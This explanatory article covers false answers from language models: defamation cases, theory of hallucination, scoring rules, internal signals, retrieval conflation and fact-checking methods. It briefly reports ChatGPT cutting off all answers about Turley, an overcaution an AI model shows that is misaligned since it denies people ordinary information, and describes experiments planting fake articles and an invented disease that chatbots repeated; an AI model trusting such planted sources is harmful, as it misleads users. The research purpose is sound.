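# False answers from language models: checking them, measuring them, and the legal and reputational harm they cause

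## False answers and the people they concern

Language models are computer programs that generate text. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Some of the text they produce is false but worded as confidently as the rest, and sometimes it concerns a real person or business. Since late 2022, a law professor, a mayor and a musician, among others, have discovered that a chatbot or search summary described them as offenders. Users need to know whether an answer is true and how far to trust the system that produced it, while the people described want to know who is responsible. Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States have begun to rule on the question of responsibility.

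One of the best documented cases began in the spring of 2023, when Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California at Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He asked for at least five examples, with quotations from newspapers. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) reproduces part of the response. One example concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor and regular media commentator. The response placed him at Georgetown University Law Center and described a complaint by a former student about a law school trip to Alaska, on which Turley had supposedly made "sexually suggestive comments" and tried to touch her. It cited The Washington Post of March 21, 2018, as the source of the quotation.

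There was no such article, trip or complaint. Turley, who works at George Washington University, wrote in *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023) that he had never taught at Georgetown, that he had not taken students on any trip in 35 years of teaching, and that nobody had ever accused him of harassment. The newspaper's staff looked for the March 2018 story and found only one article from that month that mentioned him, about a former student of his. Volokh checked all five examples and judged that three appeared to be false. A reader who happened to check only one of the other two would have come away with more confidence in the whole list.

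### What a language model does when it answers

A language model handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. In training, engineers run it over an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it until it predicts well which piece comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every piece that could follow the text so far, adds one of the likelier pieces to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

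No step in that loop looks up a fact. Many answers are still right because true statements recur in the training text, which makes them likely continuations, but a false sentence can be a likely continuation too. An answer to Volokh's question needed a law school, a professor, an accusation and a newspaper quotation, and the model supplied all of them, along with a date. How providers train and test their models helps explain why the method fails on some facts and not on others.

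Many systems now use retrieval, fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, are one example. Retrieval brings in material newer than the training text and usually gives the user links to check. An answer is grounded if the source it cites fully supports it. A grounded answer can still be false because its source is wrong, and an answer can also be true even though the page it cites does not contain it.

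Retrieval does not guarantee even that an answer is grounded in its sources, because the model still composes the sentences. In April 2023, reporters at The Washington Post put Volokh's question to Microsoft's Bing, a search chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing repeated the false claim about Turley and listed among its sources a newspaper column that Turley had just published about the claim being false. The free version of ChatGPT refused to answer, citing its content policy. Declining to answer is called abstention, and here it was plainly the better result.

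### Four kinds of false answer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, defines it similarly, as fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adds that the text often carries no sign that any of it is invented. Some researchers object to the word because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the psychological term for filling a gap in memory with invention. Others argue for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk produced without regard for whether it is true.

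Researchers usually classify hallucinations by how the output relates to a source text. In the scheme Alansari and Luqman describe, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain, which may even be correct. This scheme works well for testing summaries. Someone dealing with a false answer about a person will find it more useful to ask where the false part came from, because that determines what evidence will disprove it and who can fix it.

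A fabrication, such as the Turley accusation or the article cited for it, has no basis in any source. Some fabrications are not hostile. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told The Washington Post that a journalist had contacted her after ChatGPT recommended her as an expert and invented relevant work by her, including an article title, a publication date and quotations. Fabrications are hard to disprove because there is no source to check them against. Failing to find an article is good evidence that it doesn't exist if the supposed publisher has a complete archive, as The Washington Post does, and weaker evidence otherwise.

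Conflation joins true facts about different people or firms into a false statement about one of them. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that Google's AI summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, who apparently lives in Newfoundland and Labrador. MacIsaac's statement of claim says the summary also listed him as being on the national sex offender registry, according to a later Canadian Press report carried by CKOM.

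Conflation is harder to catch than fabrication, because a sceptical reader who searches for the surname and the offence may well find genuine reports about the other person. It is also hard to remove. After Google amended its results for MacIsaac's name, a search for his name and a town connected to the other man still produced a summary saying that he had been "convicted of sexual assault". That summary later disappeared too. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, treats conflation as a distinct risk for anyone with a public name, because every fact in the answer may be accurate about somebody.

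Some false answers misstate a person's role in a real event. Brian Hood, mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, discovered in late 2022 that ChatGPT's output described him as having pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe a foreign official and served time in prison. According to ACS, Hood was actually the whistleblower in a bribery case involving a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia.

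A language model can give a false answer by accurately repeating a source that is wrong. Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published an April Fools' story in 2020 about a Guinness World Record for the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank the same afternoon. Five years later he found the record presented as fact in a Google AI Overview, he told the BBC in *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*. A driving-lessons website had also repeated the story. People can exploit this deliberately. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, posted an invented article on his own little-read website about the best hot-dog eaters in his profession, and chatbots repeated it. He describes the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Such answers are grounded in their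 sources, so a check that only compares an answer with its citation will pass them.

Some false answers state facts that used to be true. Out-of-date information was among the most common faults in a study of about 3,000 answers to news questions, which the European Broadcasting Union published in October 2025. RNZ (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" when a broadcaster asked who the pope was, after Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions answers that still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. Mistakes about popes and chancellors are easy to notice and do little damage. Outdated answers are more serious for a private person whose conviction an appeal court has quashed, or for a firm that has emerged from insolvency, because old pages that were correct when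 written stay online and few readers will know that anything has changed.

### Provider, deployer, user and third party

A false answer can involve four parties. The provider is the company that makes or runs the model, such as OpenAI or Google. The deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own service or work, such as a law firm that drafts with it or a shop with a chatbot on its website. The user asks the question. The third party is a person or business that the false answer concerns or affects but that did not ask for it. One company can be both provider and deployer, as Google is when it uses its own model for AI Overviews in its search engine.

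A single false sentence can affect several third parties in different ways. The one about Turley put at risk his reputation, which defamation law protects. (Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's or firm's reputation.) The sentence was also inaccurate personal data (wrong information about an identifiable person), and European data protection law lets people demand correction of such data even when the error is not shameful. It also linked Georgetown to a harassment complaint against a teacher the school had never employed, and credited The Washington Post with a report its journalists never wrote.

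That last interest, in a name, applies even when nobody is accused of anything. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, listed on Techdirt five supposed experts from his organisation whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. None of them exists. Invented spokespeople are a problem for an organisation that relies on its reputation for expertise, even if their quotations are sensible.

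MacIsaac's case shows the business interest most directly, since he lost a booking. He also told The Globe and Mail that he was afraid for his safety and worried about trouble at the American border. Generated text that reaches a court can affect a client's interest in a fair hearing. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a New Mexico lawyer who filed false claims from ChatGPT in a client's murder appeal. The court held the lawyer in contempt and imposed a $5,000 sanction, and disciplinary proceedings followed.

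Of the four parties, the third party, the person named in the false answer, is in the weakest position. Providers address their warnings to users. When Turley's case became public, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company tries to make clear to people who sign up for ChatGPT that its answers may be inaccurate. Google's chatbot at the time, Bard, showed a similar warning in fine print below each query. Turley had not typed the question and saw no such warning. A disclaimer may even weaken the named person's libel claim. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that such a claim under American law would probably need a reader who reasonably believed the statement, and a provider can argue that a reader with a warning on the screen had no reason to believe it.

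The third party also did not choose the tool. A user who distrusts an answer can ask again, open the links or go elsewhere, and a deployer can test a system before using it. The person described can take no such precautions and may not know afterwards that the answer was given. A chatbot's answer is harder for its subject to find than a falsehood in a newspaper, which leaves printed copies, because it appears on one screen and the next person to ask may get different words. Turley learned of the false answer about him from an email that Volokh happened to send. Hood heard from his constituents, according to Fortune (2023), and MacIsaac found out when a concert was cancelled. MacIsaac still does not know whether other promoters read the summary and decided not to book him without telling him.

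These people all have a public profile, and others had some reason to tell them about the false answers. Volokh worried about searches before a job interview or a date, where the reader draws a conclusion about someone and that person never hears why. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many people false answers have affected, and they probably overrepresent prominent people.

Finding a false answer does not settle much either. The usual next step is to give the provider notice that a specific output is false, so that the provider can no longer claim it did not know. Hood gave OpenAI notice in a letter of 21 March 2023 and allowed it 28 days to correct the errors. He later dropped his plan to sue, telling The Courier that he could not afford to spend tens of thousands of dollars on the case. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million but ended the action on 29 July 2026, as Powless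 (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. By late 2024, ChatGPT was breaking off its responses when users asked about Turley, a remedy he had not wanted. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) describes this as being first defamed and then deleted.

The problem persists in later systems. James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that he alleges falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his amended complaint of October 2026, which alleges that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told the company they were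 wrong. Keene has not yet proved these allegations, and Google had not responded to the amended complaint when the summary appeared.

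## Why language models state falsehoods

Falsehoods can enter during either of a language model's two training stages, or through the retrieval that many products add afterwards. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The result is called a base model. In the second, post-training, providers adjust the base model so that it answers questions usefully and, among other things, produces fewer falsehoods.

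In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Errors from pretraining

Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text, but a base model would generate errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

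Let V be the set of valid statements of some kind and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The sorting test draws half its items from the training distribution, where everything is valid, and half at random from E. Any language model can take the test. Look up the probability the model assigns to a statement, and label the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|. The theorem then links the two error rates:

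generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the share of the model's outputs that fall in E. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

One kind of sorting mistake is a false statement above the threshold. The model generates such a statement with probability greater than 1/|E|, but it appears in the sorting test with probability only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the sorting error. The other kind is a valid statement below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up a share m of the training distribution. They then make up m/2 of the sorting test, and all of them are mislabelled. If the model is calibrated, about the same share m of its output also lies below the threshold. Valid statements below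 the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

The result is strong when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. The usual training objective pushes δ towards zero, because a model that put too much or too little weight above the threshold could improve its score just by rescaling. The result assumes error-free training text, which is unrealistic, but mistakes in that text should only make the model err more.

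What makes sorting hard is the absence of a pattern. Spelling follows rules that a model can pick up from examples, while one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. For arbitrary facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once:

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

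Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should err on at least about 20% of all birthday facts. With δ at zero, the correction terms lower this bound to roughly 19% for a billion training examples and 8% for a million.

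The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts of some kind appeared only once, many more of that kind probably never appeared at all. A calibrated model has to err on these missing facts, but it could memorise the ones that appeared once.

This is why the theory predicts more errors about people who rarely appear in print. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong. Other people's birthdays may appear only in an obituary, and other details of their lives only in the minutes of a town meeting. A question about such a person is likely to ask for something the training text never contained. The bound is an average over a class of facts, so it can't be used to predict whether a model will err about a particular person. It also gives no information about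 yes-or-no questions, because |E| is 1 and the term 2/|E| exceeds any possible singleton rate. The bound is strongest for open requests with a vast number of plausible wrong answers, such as Volokh's request for five cases with quotations.

The theory doesn't explain invented references well. Publications tend to be mentioned repeatedly, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other works, so their singleton rate (the share that appear only once in the training data) should be low, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the form of the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They give letter counting as a clearer example of a model poorly suited to its task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model may receive the word as the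 pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the singleton bound that did not include prompts or the option of abstaining. The same year, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli called hallucination inevitable and an innate limitation of language models in the title of their paper. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a 2025 survey of the field by Li, Wang and colleagues, also describes it as unavoidable.

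Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a table of questions and answers with a calculator and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality above implies that this system would be badly calibrated, but a finished chatbot doesn't have to match the statistics of its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

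Much of the disagreement is about how to define hallucination. Li and colleagues count any response outside the set of acceptable answers as a hallucination. If that set leaves out "I don't know", a model is certain to hallucinate on any question whose answer nobody can find, because even abstaining counts. Kalai and colleagues treat abstention as a valid response. Their definition is more useful for third parties who could be harmed by a false accusation, since "I don't know" contains no accusation.

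Their reply leaves open how much usefulness a system loses by abstaining. The table-and-calculator system is truthful but almost useless. Other theorists, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have formalised a trade-off in which a model that generalises beyond its training text either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output. Nobody has shown that a system can avoid falsehoods while answering as wide a range of questions as users now expect.

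### How grading rewards guessing

If abstaining is possible, why do finished chatbots not do it more? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests by which developers compare models. Most of these give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Let c be the probability that a model's best available answer is right. The expected scores are:

- guessing: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c
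- abstaining: 0

When a test gives zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining because a guess might be right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of all questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If the models are ranked only by accuracy, o4-mini comes out ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

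The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score from guessing becomes:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's chance of being right, c, is greater than the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) A model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 from guessing under the old rule. Under the new one, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

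Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule changes which system looks better. As a safeguard against errors, they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. On the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

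The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but there is weaker evidence for its claim that test scores cause chatbots to guess. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a good safeguard look bad, but it didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Providers also don't have to put test scores first. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored two points lower than its predecessor on accuracy, and providers can train models to abstain.

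### Signals inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, has found that even when a model answers wrongly, something in it usually distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. By changing these signals, they made a chat model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent attributes for entities it did not.

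*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer a question or decline it. When the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, it filled in pickleball. When they asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers identified "can't answer" features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) that seem to be active by default in any chat. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random.

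The suppression can go wrong when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. The model declined to answer when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team. However, the team's methods give a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to alter the features far beyond normal levels to change the output.

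Familiarity with a name does not ensure an accurate answer in other models either. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four small Polish models on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Signals that the models computed before the first word of an answer separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. But of the 2,520 answers, only two were refusals and one was hedged. The models also made errors about the famous athletes. Under strict grading, the smallest model described none of the 42 correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 19. A more lenient standard raised these figures to 6 and 33.

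Besides the people the singleton bound covers, someone who is moderately well known may be at particular risk, because the name is common enough in the training text to suppress a refusal while most facts about the person are missing. Turley fits that description, but it is only a guess that this mechanism produced the answer about him.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), using 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable items. A model scores the possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its response. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens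 that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions they could not answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%).

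By switching components off and on, the team traced the margin to a small part of each model, a median of 5.2% of its components. Components that push towards answering are mostly in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining come later. The later push is often too weak to reverse the earlier one. Strengthening it moderately reduced wrongful answers by about a third, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable questions. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate wrongful answers. A small separate program that read the same components did better, choosing correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models themselves. It also cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%.

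This evidence suggests that some hallucinations occur because a signal already in the model goes unused, so providers may be able to reduce them by using that signal. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, so it does not explain wrong answers to questions that have right ones, such as questions about a person whose true record is in print. The models studied are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, although the method worked on two with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

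### How a search-based answer merges two people

Retrieval supplies facts that training missed and reduces hallucination. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, it does not remove the reward for guessing, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favours a guess when the search finds no clear answer. Retrieval can also lead a model to conflate separate pieces of information.

Suppose two roofing firms in different towns have nearly the same name, and a court fined one of them for taking deposits and never starting work. A customer of the other firm types its name and "is it a scam?" The search step looks for pages that match those words. News reports about the fined firm rank high because they contain the word "scam", which the honest firm's website probably doesn't. The system then passes the model short extracts, not whole pages. An extract from the middle of a report may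 refer to the firm only as "the company", while the town and registration number are in a paragraph that the system left out.

The model now has a question about one firm and several extracts that appear to be about it. It writes a likely continuation, and a sentence linking the firm named in the question to the fine in the extracts is very likely. The customer reads that the firm took deposits and did no work. Links to genuine reports appear below the answer, but none of those reports contains that sentence. The wording of the question helped to produce it, because the word "scam" determined which pages the search returned and also set the subject of the answer. A neutral question about the firm's opening hours would probably have brought up its own site.

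This account is an inference from how such systems work, and the evidence supports its parts separately. MacIsaac's case shows that the search words can affect the answer, since adding the name of a town was enough to bring back the false claim of a conviction. The Munich case, discussed with the German claims, is another example of conflation.

Experiments show that a language model can confuse two similar people even when it has the facts to tell them apart. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families to choose between the two. Across 2,925 questions, the models chose wrongly between 2.50% and 37.23% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the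 wrong cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the deciding fact on its own.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to frequency. If the training text links one candidate answer to a topic much more often than another, that association can outweigh the detail in the prompt. In their example, a model prompted for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" may still choose Einstein over Fermi because Einstein's name appears so often with the theory. Their mathematical derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is a large part of what needs explaining. They also switched web search off, so the result applies only by analogy to models that use retrieval.

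In another of their examples, which is closer to the leading question, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because the short distance outweighs the need to have the car there. The word "scam" may likewise outweigh a less conspicuous detail, such as the name of a town.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested how models respond to unsuitable source text, though with only ten questions of each type and with older OpenAI models. When the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini still answered three of the ten questions. When two sources contradicted each other, it answered all ten. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it answered none of these questions, but it also declined to answer one of ten answerable questions. An automatic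 check that compared repeated answers, rephrased the question and measured how much of the answer's wording came from the sources was less effective. It let through seven of the ten answers based on contradictory sources. Those answers were consistent across attempts, and each had support in one of the two sources.

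## Checking whether an answer is true

Most claims in a language model's answer are about the world outside the model, and a reader can check them there. For example, anyone with access to The Washington Post's archive could find out within minutes that the newspaper had never published the article that a model cited against Jonathan Turley. The text alone doesn't show whether a claim is true, because an invented date looks exactly like a remembered one, and the internal signals that partly separate them do not appear on the screen.

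Some claims cannot be checked. There may be no record, as with a remark that one person supposedly made to another on a trip, or the records may be closed to outsiders. A stranger who reads that a private individual once had treatment for addiction cannot consult the medical files, and the only person who could settle the matter usually doesn't know that the answer exists. The stranger has no more reason to believe such a claim than to believe an anonymous note. Providers can argue that users can check answers for themselves, and the discussion of the German claims includes one court's response to that argument.

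### Splitting the answer and finding sources

The basic procedure is the same one magazine fact-checkers use. The checker splits the answer into separate claims, finds a source for each, reads it to see whether it supports the claim, and then judges whether the source is reliable, though any of these steps can fail. Lawyers and some other professionals have a duty to do a similar check before they rely on generated text.

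Splitting an answer into claims matters because some can be right and others wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a falsehood. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.97^10, or about 74%. With thirty such claims, it drops to about 40%.

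Real errors tend to cluster. A model that has confused two people will probably get several things wrong in the same answer, so more answers are entirely free of error than if errors were independent. However the errors are distributed, the share of ten-claim answers with no errors must lie between 70% and 97%.

When listing the claims to check, readers most easily leave out the claim that a fact is about the right person or firm. Google's summary about Ashley MacIsaac, for example, needed a source for the claim that the convicted man was the fiddler. It helps to write out each claim with the full name and a detail unique to that person or firm, such as a date of birth or a company number.

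Links in the answer are the obvious place to look for sources, and most answers now have some. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models told to cite their sources gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers about the news, but citing more often did not go with higher accuracy.

Some links in chatbots' answers don't work. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, collected 1,517 references from nine chatbots in July 2025 and had to adapt their scoring system to handle references that were invented or inaccessible. A dead link does not prove that the chatbot invented the reference, since publishers move and delete pages. A reader can then search for the title in the publisher's archive, or for the address in a web archive. If neither has a trace of the page, invention is the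 more likely explanation.

It is difficult to show that something never happened. How much a search that finds nothing proves depends on how likely it was to succeed if the event was real. Suppose a reader initially thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false. If the search would find 95% of real cases, finding nothing should lower the probability to about 5%. If it would find only 30%, the probability should fall only to 41%. Searching a newspaper's own archive is close to the first case, and searching the web for a private person's supposed conviction in a local court is closer to the second.

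Models also have trouble recognizing when nothing matches a question. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used the question of which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. None had, but chatbots gave wrong answers more often than right ones because many pages met some of the conditions but not all. Models can also deny something that did happen. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview denied that there were any credible reports of Hogan's death, while a Daily Mail headline just below referred to it.

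### Whether the source supports the claim

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. When someone asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview gave the year as 1987 and linked to three pages. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. According to the Miami Herald article, one link went to a Facebook post with no opening date, another to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader who opened the Wikipedia article would at least have noticed the conflict.

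The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often AI Overviews have such problems. Oumi ran the 4,326 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test as Google searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions. It repeated the searches in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. An automated browser saved each overview and the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared each overview with the correct answer, and Oumi's own detector, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

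Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds, but the answers became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%. In February, only 39% of the overviews that Oumi could assess were both correct and fully supported, and the linked passages supported 67% of individual claims.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. A spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google prefers a smaller version of the test with fact-checked answers, but Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. Errors in SimpleQA affect the accuracy figures much more than the grounding figures, because HallOumi++ compared the overviews with their sources and did not need SimpleQA's answers. The choice of questions affects both.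 The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA is harder than ordinary use because it consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It adds that nobody compared the overviews with what users would have learned from ordinary search results.

The study's most quoted figure, tens of millions of false answers an hour, is unreliable for the same reason. It comes from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's searches, more than 5 trillion a year, but many searches produce no overview and most are probably easier than SimpleQA questions.

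The grounding figures also have weaknesses. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that its links highlighted, so support elsewhere on the same page did not count. Someone who read the whole page would probably find support more often than the study did. The standard is also strict, since one unsupported claim makes the whole overview ungrounded. Oumi sells tools for building detectors like HallOumi++, and it reports checking HallOumi++ by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. Even so, the same method found a much higher ungrounded share in February than in October, and a general bias in the detector would not easily explain that increase.

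### Whether the source is reliable

A source can fully support a claim and still be false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed this with an invented disease called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long at a screen. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) in early 2024.

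Chatbots then began to suggest the disease to people who described the symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that they suggested other conditions first, and raised this one after the user had ruled out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies and had mentioned long hours in front of a screen. She attributes this to the web text that companies collect for training. Chatbots that search the web could also have found the pages directly, and she does not distinguish between the two routes.

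Anyone who read the preprints would have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the university and its city do not exist. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A peer-reviewed journal then published an article by other researchers that cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal was real, and the article had none of these signs of a hoax. The journal retracted it in March 2026.

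The remedy is to trace a claim to its origin. Ten pages that repeat one blog post count as one source. People who repeated the story about Cwmbran's roundabouts could have found that it began as an April Fools' story. An accusation should trace back to a source such as a court judgment or a report by a named journalist. AI Overviews often cite weaker material. Among the 5,380 sources in the Oumi study, Facebook was the second most cited and Reddit the fourth, according to the Miami Herald article.

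### Asking again, and asking the model

Google may generate a new overview each time someone searches, so the same question can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart. A check therefore applies only to the wording the reader saw. Anyone who may want to complain should save that wording at once, with the question, date and time.

Asking a model the same question several times can expose an error. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, at least two of them had to be wrong. Getting the same answer each time is much weaker evidence that the answer is true, since a model can repeat a false statement every time.

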